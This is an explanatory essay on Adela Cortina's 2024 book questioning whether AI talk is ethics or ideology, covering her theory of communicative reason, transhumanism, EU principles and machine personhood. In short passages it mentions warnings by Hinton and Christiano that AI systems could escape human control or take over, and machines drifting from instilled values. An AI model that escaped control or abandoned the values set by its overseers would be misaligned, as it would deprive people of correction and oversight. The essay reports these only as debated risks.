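# Adela Cortina's book ¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial? (2024)

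## What is the book, and how does it grow out of Cortina's earlier work?

*¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* (2024), in English "Ethics or ideology of artificial intelligence?", is a book by the Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina about the demand for an ethics of AI and the interests that some of the talk about AI serves. Its subtitle translates as "The eclipse of communicative reason in a technologised society". Paidós, an imprint of the Planeta group, published the book in Spanish on 9 October 2024. It has 256 pages, according to Paidós' rights page, *Ethics or Ideology of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024).

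Born in Valencia in 1947, Cortina wrote her doctoral thesis on the idea of God in Kant. She then went to Munich on a research scholarship, where she got to know the philosophy of Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, which has shaped her work. She became a professor of moral philosophy in 1986 and is now professor emerita at the University of Valencia. In 2008 she became the first woman to join Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences, which dates from 1857. Manuel G. Pascual (2024), who interviewed her for *El País*, credits her with more than thirty books. The best known include *Aporofobia* (2017), on the rejection of the poor, and *¿Para qué sirve realmente la ética?*, which won the National Essay Prize.

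In the prologue, which the magazine *Ethic* printed as *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* (2025), Cortina writes that people who fear AI and people who expect wonders from it have both asked for an ethics to go with it. Some enthusiasts go much further and promise an end to illness, old age and death, or a new species superior to ours. Cortina calls such promises ideology when people pass them off as science and they help to attract investment or power. She also holds that the machines we have are instruments, however well they perform, and that people may use them but should not hand decisions over to them. She worries that manipulation is crowding honest argument out of public life, because people need such argument to decide what the instruments are for.

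If machines cannot choose the ends they serve, people have to, and people who no longer reason with one another will in practice leave the choice to whoever has money or power. In a paper for the Academy, *¿Inteligencia artificial comunicativa?* (2026), Cortina looked back on the book's aims and put the one in its subtitle first. She had wanted to draw attention to the eclipse of communicative reason, because that kind of reason sustains the relation of subject to subject, which she regards as the only way to a democratic society.

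### The twelve chapters

In chapter 1, Cortina approaches the question of what makes us human through fiction. She starts with Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me*, in which a man buys a manufactured human who cannot understand a lie. She then discusses H. G. Wells's Doctor Moreau, who tries to turn animals into people by surgery and by having them recite a law, and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Her main question is whether intelligent machines are instruments or will gradually take our place. In chapter 2, she distinguishes special AI (systems for particular tasks), general AI (systems with human-like intelligence) and superior AI (systems that surpass humans), and identifies separate ethical problems for each.

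Chapter 3 is about transhumanism and posthumanism, movements that hope to enhance human beings through technology or to see a superior kind of being succeed them. Chapter 4 covers the European Union's rules for trustworthy AI and the principles behind them. Chapters 5 to 7 are about robots. In chapter 6, the longest in the book at 26 pages, Cortina compares five ethical theories that engineers might try to build into a machine, based on duty, utility, virtue, capabilities and dialogue. In chapter 7 she asks whether machines could also count as persons. Chapter 8, on freedom and technological determinism, is only six pages long.

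Chapters 9 to 11 turn from AI to public language, with headings on dictators who like to look democratic, "post-veracity", the fear of isolation that keeps people quiet, "moralistic aggression" and obscure language as an ideological weapon. They fill 58 pages, as many as the three chapters on robots, machine ethics and persons. None of their sixteen section headings mentions AI, algorithms or machines. Basilo A. Martínez-Villa's *Reseña* (2026), a chapter-by-chapter review in a Mexican journal of information studies, doesn't mention AI in its summary of these three chapters either. A reader who wants only the philosophy of AI could stop at page 144, but the book's subtitle would make little sense without the chapters that follow. Chapter 12 returns to AI through education and closes with a section on how to teach what Cortina calls cordial autonomy.

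### Three kinds of reason, three interests

Cortina connects these parts with a theory of reason taken from the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists active from the 1920s on, and from its heirs. Instrumental reason is reasoning about the best means to an end, without asking whether the end is worth pursuing. Strategic reason is instrumental reason applied to other people, whom the reasoner treats as things to influence for his or her own advantage. Communicative reason is reasoning between people who seek mutual understanding and give each other reasons they could accept.

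Suppose a company wants to build a road through a village. Its engineer reasons instrumentally by working out the cheapest route. Its agent reasons strategically by spreading a rumour that house prices are about to collapse, so that the owners will sell early. Neither of them questions whether there should be a road at all. If the company and the villagers meet to discuss that question, and each side is willing to change its mind, they are reasoning communicatively.

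The word "eclipse" also comes from the Frankfurt School. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Max Horkheimer, one of the school's founders, argued that reasoning about means had driven out reasoning about ends. In Cortina's account, philosophers found a way out of that eclipse when they discovered communicative reason, but communicative reason is now being eclipsed too.

In Habermas's account of communicative reason, anyone who speaks in order to reach an understanding implicitly claims that the words are intelligible, that what they state is true, that the speaker means them, and that the utterance is right by norms both sides can accept. A listener may challenge any of these claims. The four claims explain the choice of topics in the later chapters better than anything about AI does. Much of chapter 9 concerns veracity, which means saying what one believes (its opposite is lying, whereas the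 opposite of truth is error). Chapter 11, on plain language, concerns intelligibility.

Cortina also relies on Habermas's 1965 lecture "Knowledge and Interest", which argues that every kind of knowledge serves a lasting human interest. He reprinted the lecture in *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*, a title that hers seems to echo. In Cortina's account, technical knowledge serves the interest in controlling nature and relates a subject to an object. Practical knowledge, which in the Kantian sense used here concerns what we ought to do, serves the interest in mutual understanding and relates a subject to another subject. Emancipatory knowledge serves the interest in getting free of ideologies.

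In the *El País* interview, Cortina applies this to AI. She told Pascual that AI is scientific and technical knowledge, so somebody has to steer it. If it is controlled by large companies seeking economic power, or by states seeking geopolitical power, she argued, nothing guarantees that they will use it well. In her view, society moves towards real emancipation when the practical interest governs the technical one, and since AI affects all of humanity, everyone should benefit from it.

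On this view, even a well-meaning company cannot learn from technical knowledge what to aim at, so the aim has to come from somewhere else. The role of emancipation in the scheme is loosely defined, though. In the interview, emancipation results when morality governs technique, while in the 2026 paper emancipatory knowledge guides the other two kinds. Habermas himself largely dropped the scheme in the 1970s in favour of his theory of communicative action. Cortina probably keeps it because it has a place for the critique of ideology, which the contrast between instrumental and communicative reason does not provide by itself.

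### The work behind the book

Cortina told Pascual that she had never imagined writing a book about AI. But much of the book's content had been in her work for years.

The earliest part of Cortina's work that the book draws on is discourse ethics, the theory of Apel and Habermas that a norm is valid if everyone affected could agree to it in free dialogue. Each affected person has a say, as what Cortina calls a valid interlocutor. In *Ética de la razón cordial* (2007) she revised the theory, arguing that moral reasoning needs feeling and mutual recognition as well as argument. She calls this version cordial reason. In *Los desafíos éticos del transhumanismo* (2022), an article on the subject of the book's third chapter, she writes that we become persons by recognising one another and are not isolated individuals who happen to start a debate.

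The cordial version requires more than taking part in argument. This matters once machines can talk, because otherwise it would be hard to say why a program that argues well should stay outside the dialogue. In chapter 1, Cortina borrows from Kant a set of natural dispositions (moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and self-respect) that a being must have before it can be receptive to duty, and she ties them to having a human body.

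Others had begun to apply cordial reason to AI before the book appeared. The philosopher Jesús Conill, Cortina's husband, submitted a paper on it, *Discourse ethics and artificial intelligence*, in March 2023. He distinguishes public opinion from public reason and warns of the "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are in the minority stop speaking up. Cortina discusses both themes in chapter 10 of her book.

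Three of her earlier books feed particular chapters:

- *Las fronteras de la persona* (2009), "The borders of the person", gave chapter 7 its title. Its subtitle assigns value to animals and dignity to humans. Fifteen years later Cortina had to draw the same border on another side, against machines.
- *Neuroética y neuropolítica* (2011) dealt with the ethics of brain science. Chapter 8 has a similar target, since by Martínez-Villa's account it is about sciences that grow imperialist once they succeed and try to explain all human conduct from their own corner, by genes or neurons for instance.
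- *Ética cosmopolita* (2021) contains a chapter on the humanities and the technosciences as a positive-sum game. Cortina still cites it for the claim that objective knowledge and understanding between people grew up together and depend on each other.

The most direct source is a sixteen-page paper, *Ética de la inteligencia artificial*, which Cortina read to the Academy on 7 May 2019 and which appears in its *Anales*. It opens in Tama New Town, a district of Tokyo, where an android named Michihito Matsuda stood in the local elections of April 2018. Matsuda promised to end corruption and came third with 4,013 votes. Two men from the technology business were behind the candidacy, and Cortina uses their example to distinguish sharply between politicians who consult an algorithm and those who hand the government over to it. She then sets out the three types of AI, discusses the guidelines that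 a European Commission expert group had published that spring, and finishes with five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice, and explicability with accountability.

Martínez-Villa says at least three of the paper's four parts went into the book, and judging by its table of contents, all four did. Chapter 2 covers virtual politicians and the three types of AI, and chapter 4 covers Europe's competitive advantage and the ethical principles. According to the review, four of the five principles keep the exact wording of the paper's subheadings.

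The book's classification of AI into three types predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In 2019 Cortina wrote that every system then in use was special AI, and in October 2024, citing experts, she told Pascual this was still true. Chapter 1 mentions generative AI and ChatGPT, but the three types are unchanged.

In her 2019 paper, Cortina already suspected that plans for superhuman machines might be a way for powerful companies to get still richer, and she asked whether the money should go to fighting poverty instead. She did not yet call this ideology, and communicative reason played no part in the paper. She added both ideas in the book, and they give it its title and subtitle.

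### Reception

The book has been widely publicized but has received very little criticism. Much of the early coverage was in Cortina's own words, in the *El País* interview and the prologue published in *Ethic*. Paidós' press sheet, *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* (2024), presents the book as a warning about dangers to democracy.

Martínez-Villa's review came out more than a year after the book and seems to be the main scholarly response so far. Most of its six pages summarise the chapters in order. The rest praises the book and adds that communication has to be active as well as truthful, and that the easier a technology is to use, the less people understand it. Martínez-Villa singles out the passage in chapter 3 on the duty of science not to lie as one of the most interesting, recommends the book as "a breath of fresh air", and objects to none of Cortina's claims.

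Cortina has done more than her reviewers to test the argument against opposing views. In her address to the Academy on 25 February 2025, she returned to the question of machines and persons and described AI as a simulation that acts "as if" it were intelligent. A year later she challenged Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, philosophers of technology whose *Communicative AI* (2025) treats chatbots as something between a person and a thing, and argued that such systems remain instruments. She has not softened her position since. On 29 October 2026 she gave the opening lecture at a conference in Cartagena on ethics in the university, and Nova Ciencia's *Conferencia de Adela Cortina sobre la IA en la UPCT* (2026) took its headline from her remark that "so-called" artificial intelligence cannot answer humanity's great questions.

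## When does Cortina call talk about AI ideology, and what does she count as ethics?

In the *El País* interview with Pascual, Cortina defined ideology as a distorted view of reality that people maintain in pursuit of certain aims. The definition requires both distortion and an aim, so it excludes honest mistakes and accurate advertising. Her 2022 article on transhumanism gives a narrower definition, in which the distorted view serves the illegitimate interests of the powerful and helps them dominate. She moves between the two definitions without comment, although the first can apply to anyone and the second only to those whose distortions serve the powerful.

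### Three types of AI

In chapter 1, Cortina asks whether "ethics of AI" means the ethics that machines act on or the ethics that people should follow when they use machines. Her answer in chapter 2, which draws on her 2019 paper, depends on the type of machine.

Special AI does particular tasks, often far better than people, because it has huge amounts of data. Cortina's main example in 2019 was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. She also listed medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and advice on loans. A person remains in charge of such a system, so its ethics is about human conduct, for instance how to protect workers' rights when machines change the labour market.

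General AI would solve problems of every kind, as people do. Cortina accepts that if anyone built it, it would be autonomous and therefore a person, with dignity, rights and responsibilities, and could perhaps stand for election. But she doesn't expect anyone to build it, because a machine without a body would only simulate feelings and intentions. In 2019 she called general AI extremely improbable, and in the 2022 article she kept that phrase and added "or rather impossible".

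Some transhumanists claim that we have a moral duty to create superior AI, meaning AI that would surpass us. Cortina replies that this could leave the world with a species of masters and a species of slaves, and the slaves would have no hope of a revolution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested giving such machines good values in advance. Cortina objects that machines that learn for themselves might not keep those values. They would then have their own ethics, which we could not control.

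### How a promise becomes ideology

Cortina traces the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wanted a name for the belief that humanity as a whole could transcend itself and still remain human. Some transhumanists today hope to do this with genetics and drugs. Cortina argues mainly against those who want to merge people with machines or move human minds into machines.

Cortina first concedes that longer lives, a healthier old age and useful AI are real possibilities. She objects to the leap from there to immortality, perpetual health, general AI and superintelligence. Kant had warned against taking a concept from a field where experience can test it and applying it in one where experience can't. Cortina says a claim that goes beyond all possible experience may be true but isn't science, and anyone who keeps presenting it as science is protecting it from criticism.

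Transhumanists say that their forecasts rest on science, and Cortina thinks this is why the public believes them. So they are using up credibility that scientists earned by testing their claims. A section of chapter 3 is titled "The first ethical duty of the technosciences is not to deceive", and the 2022 article is blunter: "A scientific utopia is simply a deception."

Cortina's last step is to ask who gains, and she suspects that the promises are meant to attract funding, prestige and power. In the article she mentions the pharmaceutical industry and powerful platforms, and in chapter 1 of the book, researchers who attract millions in investment by announcing that machines will outdo us. This step has the least evidence behind it. In the article she raises the suspicion as a rhetorical question and names no investor or sum of money. She comes closest when she notes that Google and NASA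 sponsored Singularity University, which grew out of the ideas of the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

She also limits the charge of ideology. In a sentence from chapter 3 that Martínez-Villa quotes, she allows people to sketch the future as a "regulative idea" based on advances already made, but not to present the sketch as established fact. A regulative idea, in Kant's sense, guides our efforts without claiming to describe anything we know. A laboratory may therefore aim to defeat ageing and explain which results give it hope, but it may not tell investors that success is certain and due in a particular year. In chapter 9, Cortina calls her own political hope, worldwide democracy, a regulative idea and denies that it is a utopia.

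### Kurzweil and the end of death

Her example in the interview was Kurzweil, who works at Google. According to Cortina, he says we will have ended death by 2048.

That doesn't match his forecasts. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil dated the "singularity", when machine intelligence far outstrips ours and people merge with it, to 2045. Cortina gives that date correctly in 2019 and 2022. Kurzweil has been more careful about death. He expects "longevity escape velocity", when medical progress gives people back a year of life expectancy for every year they live, in the early 2030s. When he promoted his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he added that this didn't guarantee that people would live forever, because they would still have accidents.

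José Luis Cordeiro and David Wood would have been a better example. They wrote *La muerte de la muerte* ("The death of death"), and Cortina herself reports that they expect death to end in 2045.

### A forecast can be self-serving and true

A forecast can be true even if somebody profits from it, though the profit is a reason to check it carefully. Vaccine makers, for example, profit when people believe that vaccines work, and vaccines do work. Cortina therefore needs an independent argument that the promises distort reality, and her argument is Kant's.

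Cortina's Kantian test, whether a claim goes beyond possible experience, fits some of her targets much better than others. Kant was thinking of questions like whether the world had a beginning in time, which no observation could settle. Cortina puts general AI and immortality in the same category, but only the claim about immortality goes beyond possible experience. The prediction that machines will outperform people at most intellectual work by 2045 may be reckless, and a company may have bad reasons for making it, but anyone alive in 2045 will be able to check it. Nobody could ever confirm that death had ended, only that certain people hadn't died yet.

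### Brussels and the five principles

Cortina's view of ethics is fairly conventional by comparison. Chapter 4 opens with the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for how European Union rules spread beyond Europe, often because global companies find it simpler to follow one strict standard everywhere. In her address to the Academy, *¿Pueden ser personas los sistemas inteligentes?*, Cortina (2025) used the term more loosely, for the EU's eagerness to regulate AI and to see others do the same. She also adopted Bradford's contrast between an American model based on the open market, a Chinese one based on the central state and a European one based on regulation.

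The European approach began with the voluntary 2019 guidelines for "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The AI Act of 2024 then made many rules binding. In 2019 Cortina presented the European approach partly as a business strategy. She argued that Europe had fallen behind China and the United States, that trust would help it catch up, and that ethics would be its competitive advantage. By February 2025 she sounded less hopeful. She wrote that the EU always backs the precautionary principle (guard against serious harm without waiting for full proof), even when this makes it less competitive, and that Donald Trump had rejected its plans outright. Her later view is sounder, because a company or continent that keeps its principles only while they are profitable is treating them as commercial policy.

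Her five principles come from AI4People, a European forum of experts, which took four of them from medical ethics and added explicability. In the 2019 paper they require the following:

- **Beneficence:** progress should serve all human beings and the sustainability of the planet.
- **Non-maleficence:** developers and users should prevent harm, including breaches of privacy, misuse of data and machine decisions that nobody supervises.
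- **Autonomy and dignity:** people should keep control and take the significant decisions themselves, and should always know whether they are talking to a machine.
- **Justice:** everyone should share fairly in the benefits. Cortina mentions a universal basic income and a tax on robots as proposals worth considering.
- **Explicability and accountability:** the people an algorithm affects should be able to find out who built it, with what biases and for what purpose.

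Autonomy and dignity come first, in the sense that the other four rest on them.

Cortina illustrates the principles with a story from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*. In 2007 the mayor of Washington, DC, set out to improve the city's failing schools. The head of the school system, Michelle Rhee, introduced a rating tool called IMPACT and dismissed the teachers who scored below a certain level. The aim of replacing favouritism with objective measurement was decent. Parents, pupils and her head all valued the teacher Sarah Wysocki, but she lost her job because she scored very low on her pupils' maths and reading results, which made up half of her rating. When she asked how the experts had calculated the score, the consultancy behind the algorithm could not tell her. Another school soon hired her.

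Cortina uses the case to argue for explanation and human supervision. But the dismissals formally satisfied the rule that a person must have the last word, since the algorithm only supplied scores and Rhee made the final decision. Wysocki lacked a reason she could examine and dispute, so in this case explicability would have protected her better than human supervision did.

Cortina told Pascual that algorithms provide results but do not make decisions, that they must never replace judges or doctors, and that people are tempted to adopt a ready-made result because it is convenient. But if a hospital's algorithm reads scans more accurately than its doctors do, a doctor who often overrules it will harm patients, and one who never does has in effect let it decide. Cortina would presumably answer that somebody has to be responsible and that only the doctor can be. That settles who must answer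 for a mistake, but it doesn't help the doctor decide when to trust the algorithm.

### Can ethics itself be ideology?

Cortina's title presents ethics and ideology as alternatives, but the two can overlap, since a company can publish a list of principles for the same reasons that it publishes an exciting forecast. The philosopher Daniel Innerarity, who works in the same tradition as Cortina, makes this point in *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2025). He finished the book in Frankfurt, at the institute where the Frankfurt School was based.

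Innerarity compares three responses to AI: pausing it, subjecting it to ethical codes, and criticising it politically. He argues that a pause would slow development too much, while ethics slows it too little and may end up accompanying thoughtless development without hindering it. He also points out that the codes become more alike as their number grows. His best example is a search engine that is transparent and doesn't discriminate. It would meet the usual ethical criteria, but one private company would still control much of the public's access to information. In Urteaga (2026), a *Reseña* of Innerarity's book, Eguzki Urteaga notes that Innerarity chooses political criticism despite its shortcomings and raises more questions than he answers. That seems fair, since Innerarity explains why codes fall short better than he explains what a regulator should do next.

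The two also disagree about what ideology is. Innerarity sees the ideology of the digital age more as thoughtlessness than as deliberate concealment, because people stop asking whether things could be arranged differently. On that view, even a sincere ethics committee can spread ideology. Under Cortina's definition, the committee's work would count as ideology only if it gave a distorted picture and somebody maintained that picture for a purpose.

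Cortina has a partial reply. Her ethics also includes the political demand that the people affected by a technology decide its direction together. Explicability, if a company took it seriously, would expose some of the power that worries Innerarity, but the five principles alone would leave the search engine's owner in the same position. In her 2026 paper she moved closer to him, writing that technology increasingly shapes our needs and desires to suit the products companies want to promote, so nobody can call it neutral and judge it only by its use. This fits awkwardly with her usual account of AI as an instrument.

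In the same paper, Cortina replies to Kate Crawford, whose *Atlas of AI* argues that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. Crawford describes it as a material thing made of fuel, labour, infrastructure and natural resources. Because AI takes so much capital to build, she says, it ends up serving those who already dominate, and in this sense it is "a certificate of power" (the Spanish edition's wording). Cortina considers the exploitation of workers and the consumption of energy urgent problems, but she thinks they concern how people produce AI and don't show that AI itself is material or that it isn't artificial.

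Cortina is right about the logic, but this is the less important half of Crawford's claim. She accepts the other half, that AI certifies power, but says only that it needs treating from another perspective before she turns to what makes human beings exceptional. Yet Crawford's point about power is closest to the title of Cortina's book. If companies design AI systems to serve dominant interests, more honest forecasts would not address the main problem.

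### Do warnings count too?

In the interview, Cortina applied the word "ideology" only to the enthusiasts, not to people who fear AI as the source of all evils. She used the word more broadly in her 2025 address, where she agreed with a group of experts that science fiction and a sensationalist press exaggerate what robots can do. She added that they do so to capture attention, and she called the result ideology. People who frighten the public can exaggerate to get attention as easily as people who make promises.

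Innerarity does apply this suspicion to warnings. He discusses the 2023 open letter whose signatories asked for a six-month pause in AI development, and argues that apocalyptic scenarios overstate what AI can do, attract attention and distract people from existing problems. He also wonders whether some signatories wanted a pause simply because they were behind their competitors.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has warned publicly that AI systems might take over. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has warned since 2023 that machines may become more intelligent than people and escape our control. Both stay within Cortina's limit because they present these outcomes as risks rather than settled science, though either could be wrong about how large the risk is.

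Cortina's own principles also support treating warnings more leniently than promises. Precaution means acting against a serious danger before the proof is complete, so people must be free to mention the danger before then. No similar principle supports believing in immortality before it is proven. Cortina's own worry about masters and slaves is a warning about machines she thinks are impossible, and it would be strange to call that ideology. A warning should count as ideology only when someone exaggerates it for gain, for example to make a product look more powerful than it is.

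### Is special AI still the only kind?

Since the book came out, Cortina has kept to her view that special AI is the only kind that exists. In 2025 she wrote that intelligent systems are competent only in a specific area. In 2026 she described the promise of general AI as an ideology without sufficient scientific basis, and said that people spread it out of a desire for economic and political power.

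Cortina's claim that existing AI works only in specific areas no longer fits the systems now in use. Deep Blue could only play chess. A single large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from enormous quantities of text and can draft a letter, write software, translate a contract and explain a proof. In a 2026 paper, Cortina describes these models as instruments for writing, research and other forms of communication. She grants that they easily pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that people can't tell it from a human being, but replies that they only calculate which word is likely to come next and understand nothing. That objection is about understanding, whereas she had distinguished special from general AI by the range of problems a system can solve.

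Cortina could also answer that none of this is general intelligence, because general intelligence needs a biological body. But then nothing a machine achieved could count against her statement, which would be a definition rather than a forecast. It would also no longer be an objection to the companies, which promise machines that can do the work, not machines with biological bodies. If "general" means able to handle many kinds of problems, the companies' promise had a better basis than she allowed.

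Someone who makes the error of treating the whole subject as ideology is likely to put off the ethical work. In 2019 Cortina recalled Kant's remark that the dagger came before the commandment not to kill. She said that even the hypothesis of superintelligence already deserved ethical attention, so that the dagger would not come first again.

Cortina's distinction between a hope and an established fact fully applies to the promise of immortality, which is no better founded than it was. A machine's ability to handle many kinds of task is not evidence that anyone will stop dying, and if AI brings better medicine, that would still be a long way from ending death.

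Her question in the 2026 paper, "Benefits for whom?", also stands. The more AI fulfils the promises she calls empty in her first complaint, the more it matters who owns the systems. She wants the people affected to decide where technology should go, in an open dialogue with reliable information. She notes that many writers would give this task to a deliberative process under the United Nations, in which citizens take part and experts advise, so that a few powerful technology companies do not decide alone.

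## Can an intelligent machine be a moral agent or a person with dignity?

For Cortina, "ethics of AI" can mean the machines' own ethics or that of the people who use them, just as "the love of God" can mean God's love for us or our love for God. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics order a robot not to harm a human being or let one come to harm, then to obey people, then to protect itself. As Cortina had pointed out in 2019, the designers would have written these laws into the robot, so they would not be the robot's own ethics, although they look like it. In Kant's terms, the robot would be heteronomous, living under someone else's law. It might not even be able to obey, because if it could save some people only by injuring the man attacking them, the law against harm would both require and forbid injuring him.

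### What Doctor Moreau's animals lacked

Cortina's case against a machine with its own ethics starts with H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896). Moreau cuts animals into human shape in a building called the House of Pain. Every day a reciter reminds them of the law: no walking on all fours, no sucking up drink, no eating meat or fish, no hunting other men. Each time he ends by asking, "Are we not Men?" The animals eventually burn down the buildings, kill Moreau and go back to the jungle. Cortina suggests that the experiment failed because nobody can really understand a moral law without a human body and the moral sense that goes with it. She sees today's "machine ethics", which she traces to a text James Gips wrote around 1991, as a second attempt at the same experiment, using silicon instead of animals.

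Her theory comes from Kant's four natural dispositions, among them conscience and self-respect, which she compares to antennae for duty. A being that lacks them can't have a duty to acquire them, because it couldn't perceive that duty. She distinguishes the foundation of morality, which is the moral law that gives us obligations, from its base, which is the natural equipment that lets us perceive the law and then follow or ignore it. Some animals seem to have part of this equipment. The primatologist Frans de Waal lists reciprocity, consolation and empathy among the building blocks of morality. Cortina replies that these don't amount to a conscience, which Charles Darwin considered by far the most important difference between us and the other animals.

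The novel illustrates that reciting a rule doesn't make the listener moral, but it can't show much more, because Wells decided how the experiment would end. Moreau's animals also had living bodies that felt pain, so the story doesn't explain why the body has to be human. Kant doesn't explain it either, since he held that the moral law binds all rational beings and didn't assume that they were all human. His four dispositions describe how people become aware of the law, and it is Cortina who ties them to the human body.

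### Autonomy, price and dignity

Engineers call a car autonomous when it drives without anyone constantly operating it. Cortina, who cites Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2008), calls this functional autonomy, meaning that the car works as if it were autonomous. In her 2025 address she said she would rather call it "external independence". Ontological and ethical autonomy is the ability to set one's own ends and bind oneself by moral law, including the freedom to break that law. Only a being with this ability is responsible for what it does. Cortina applies the distinction to weapons that find and attack targets without an operator, and says they are no more autonomous than landmines. She is right that the people who built or deployed the weapon are to blame, but the comparison understates the danger because a landmine can't go looking for a target.

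Dignity depends on autonomy. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. If a thing has a price, we can exchange it for an equivalent, as we would replace a worn-out robot with a new one. A being with dignity has no equivalent, and it has dignity because it is capable of morality.

Cortina admits that nobody can verify dignity by experiment. Jeremy Bentham dismissed natural rights as nonsense on stilts, and the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre compared believing in them to believing in witches and unicorns. Cortina agrees that rights are not objects anyone could find, but says we recognise dignity in beings that can set their own ends and act on laws they would want everyone to follow. The dispute about machines therefore has to be about whether they have that ability.

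### Two million opinions about a car crash

Chapter 6 opens with a case in which engineers seem to need an ethics for a machine straight away. If a self-driving car can't avoid killing someone, whom should it kill? In her 2025 address, Cortina discusses "The Moral Machine Experiment", which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018 after putting this question to two million people through a website. Visitors saw a car in an unavoidable accident and chose between two outcomes. The cases varied in nine ways, such as whether the victims were people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, young or old, and many or few. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

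By Martínez-Villa's account, Cortina objects that a common preference isn't automatically a duty, and that people often confuse the two. In the study, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, so if majority preference determined what was right, whom a car should kill would depend on the country. A German government commission had decided in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by personal features such as age, whatever the public prefers. Awad and colleagues didn't claim to have found the correct answer, only that lawmakers should know about these preferences, which is a reasonable use of a survey.

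Cortina considers five ethical theories that might supply the machine's ethics if a survey can't. They would lead to different designs for a robot that looks after an old woman who refuses her medicine. An engineer who relied on duty would give the robot rules, such as never to force or deceive a patient. A utilitarian would have it work out which action would produce the most well-being. An engineer who relied on virtue would train it on examples until it behaved as a good nurse does. The capabilities approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum helped to develop, focuses on what people are really able to do and be, so the robot would have to protect both the woman's health and her control over her own life. Under the dialogue approach, the woman, her family and the nurses would discuss what rules they could all accept.

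Of the five candidates, Cortina prefers dialogue. Martínez-Villa calls her version "dialogical deontologism", in which duties arise from communicative action. It follows from discourse ethics, and it explains what was missing from the car survey, where people picked a victim without having to give anyone a reason. An engineer can at least try to program the other four candidates as rules, calculations or habits. But if a machine can't take part in dialogue, people have to hold it and then give the machine the result. Her choice of theory therefore leads back to the ethics of the people who use AI.

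### Electronic persons

European politicians had already considered giving some robots a form of personhood. Mady Delvaux's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), a draft report for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons". They would have specific rights and obligations, including making good any damage they caused. A register would also link each robot to a fund that covered its liabilities, according to Fortune (2016). Patrick Schwarzkopf of the German engineering association VDMA told reporters that electronic personhood might happen in 50 years but not in 10.

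Cortina says that the proposal fortunately came to nothing, partly because more than 200 experts attacked it. However, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* records that a large majority adopted a resolution based on the report. The resolution still asked the European Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots "in the long run", as Out-Law News' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws* reported. The experts addressed their open letter to the Commission, which never proposed such a status. The letter had more than 150 signatories in April 2018 (Euronews, 2018) and 257 by 8 June (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). The experts called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", using Cortina's word "ideological" six years before her book.

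Cortina agrees with the experts' conclusion but rejects their argument from human rights. In the passage that Gizmodo quotes, the experts wrote that a robot's status can't derive from that of a natural person, because the robot would then hold human rights such as dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship. That would contradict the European charters, which in Cortina's reading cover only human beings. She answers that this would follow if robots were persons, but that it is no reason to deny that they are. If we recognised them as persons, we would have to extend the charters or write new ones.

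Cortina is clearly right as a point of logic. A constitution that gave the vote only to men was no evidence that women couldn't judge political questions. But the experts were advising lawmakers, who need to know that a new status would conflict with treaties they have signed. The RENFORCE Blog suggests that the letter could also be read as objecting that rights for robots might restrict the rights of people. Cortina's reply doesn't answer that objection, because it concerns how the new status would affect everyone else.

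The committee's idea also had less to do with dignity than the word "person" implies. A company is a legal person that can own property and pay damages, but nobody thinks it has dignity. Cortina's more practical complaint is that calling a robot a person draws attention away from the responsibility of the people who built and used it. A robot owns nothing, so its owner or an insurer has to pay any damages.

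### The participant's point of view

In the 2025 address, Cortina argued that robots aren't persons because they lack several capacities of full moral agents. Full moral agents have beliefs, free will, and moral emotions such as guilt and shame. They can reflect slowly on what they did and discover their own motives by talking to people close to them. They can do their duty because it is their duty. A year later, Cortina added a reason from Habermas that she considered the most forceful.

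People can approach the world as observers or as participants. Observers describe objects and events in the third person, while participants speak in the first person to others who can answer. If a friend breaks a promise, an observer might explain it by tiredness or a bad memory. As a participant, you ask "Why did you do that?", assuming that your friend could have acted otherwise and owes you a reason. Cortina thinks we become aware of our freedom and responsibility in exchanges like this. She says that machines can only be observers, and that dialogue reveals the difference between real and functional autonomy.

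Cortina is partly answering the philosopher John Danaher, who wrote about people who marry artificial partners. One was Zheng Jiajia, a Chinese engineer who in 2017 held a wedding with a robot he had built. Danaher argues that we can't look inside anyone, human or robot, and that we infer a person's feelings from behaviour. If a robot consistently behaves as if it loved someone, he argues, we could make the same inference. Cortina replies that this treats people only as observers see them. When we argue with someone or ask for an apology, we don't first work out from their movements that they are probably conscious.

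Chatbots make this reply harder to use. They say "I", explain their answers, admit mistakes and apologise. Cortina accepts that they easily pass the Turing test, so dialogue alone doesn't distinguish them from people. She can say that a chatbot's "I" is empty because nobody is speaking, but this assumes that the chatbot lacks consciousness and intention, so the argument from dialogue can't also prove that it lacks them.

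### Persons, things and something in between

In *Communicative AI* (2025), Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel take chatbots' talk more seriously. Cortina quotes their main argument, that we have divided the world into persons and things for 2,000 years and large language models fit neither category well. They argue that these models aren't persons, but aren't like other objects either, "because they talk to us". Their book includes a picture of a gravestone for logocentrism, which here means the belief that only human beings have *logos*, Aristotle's word for reasoned speech.

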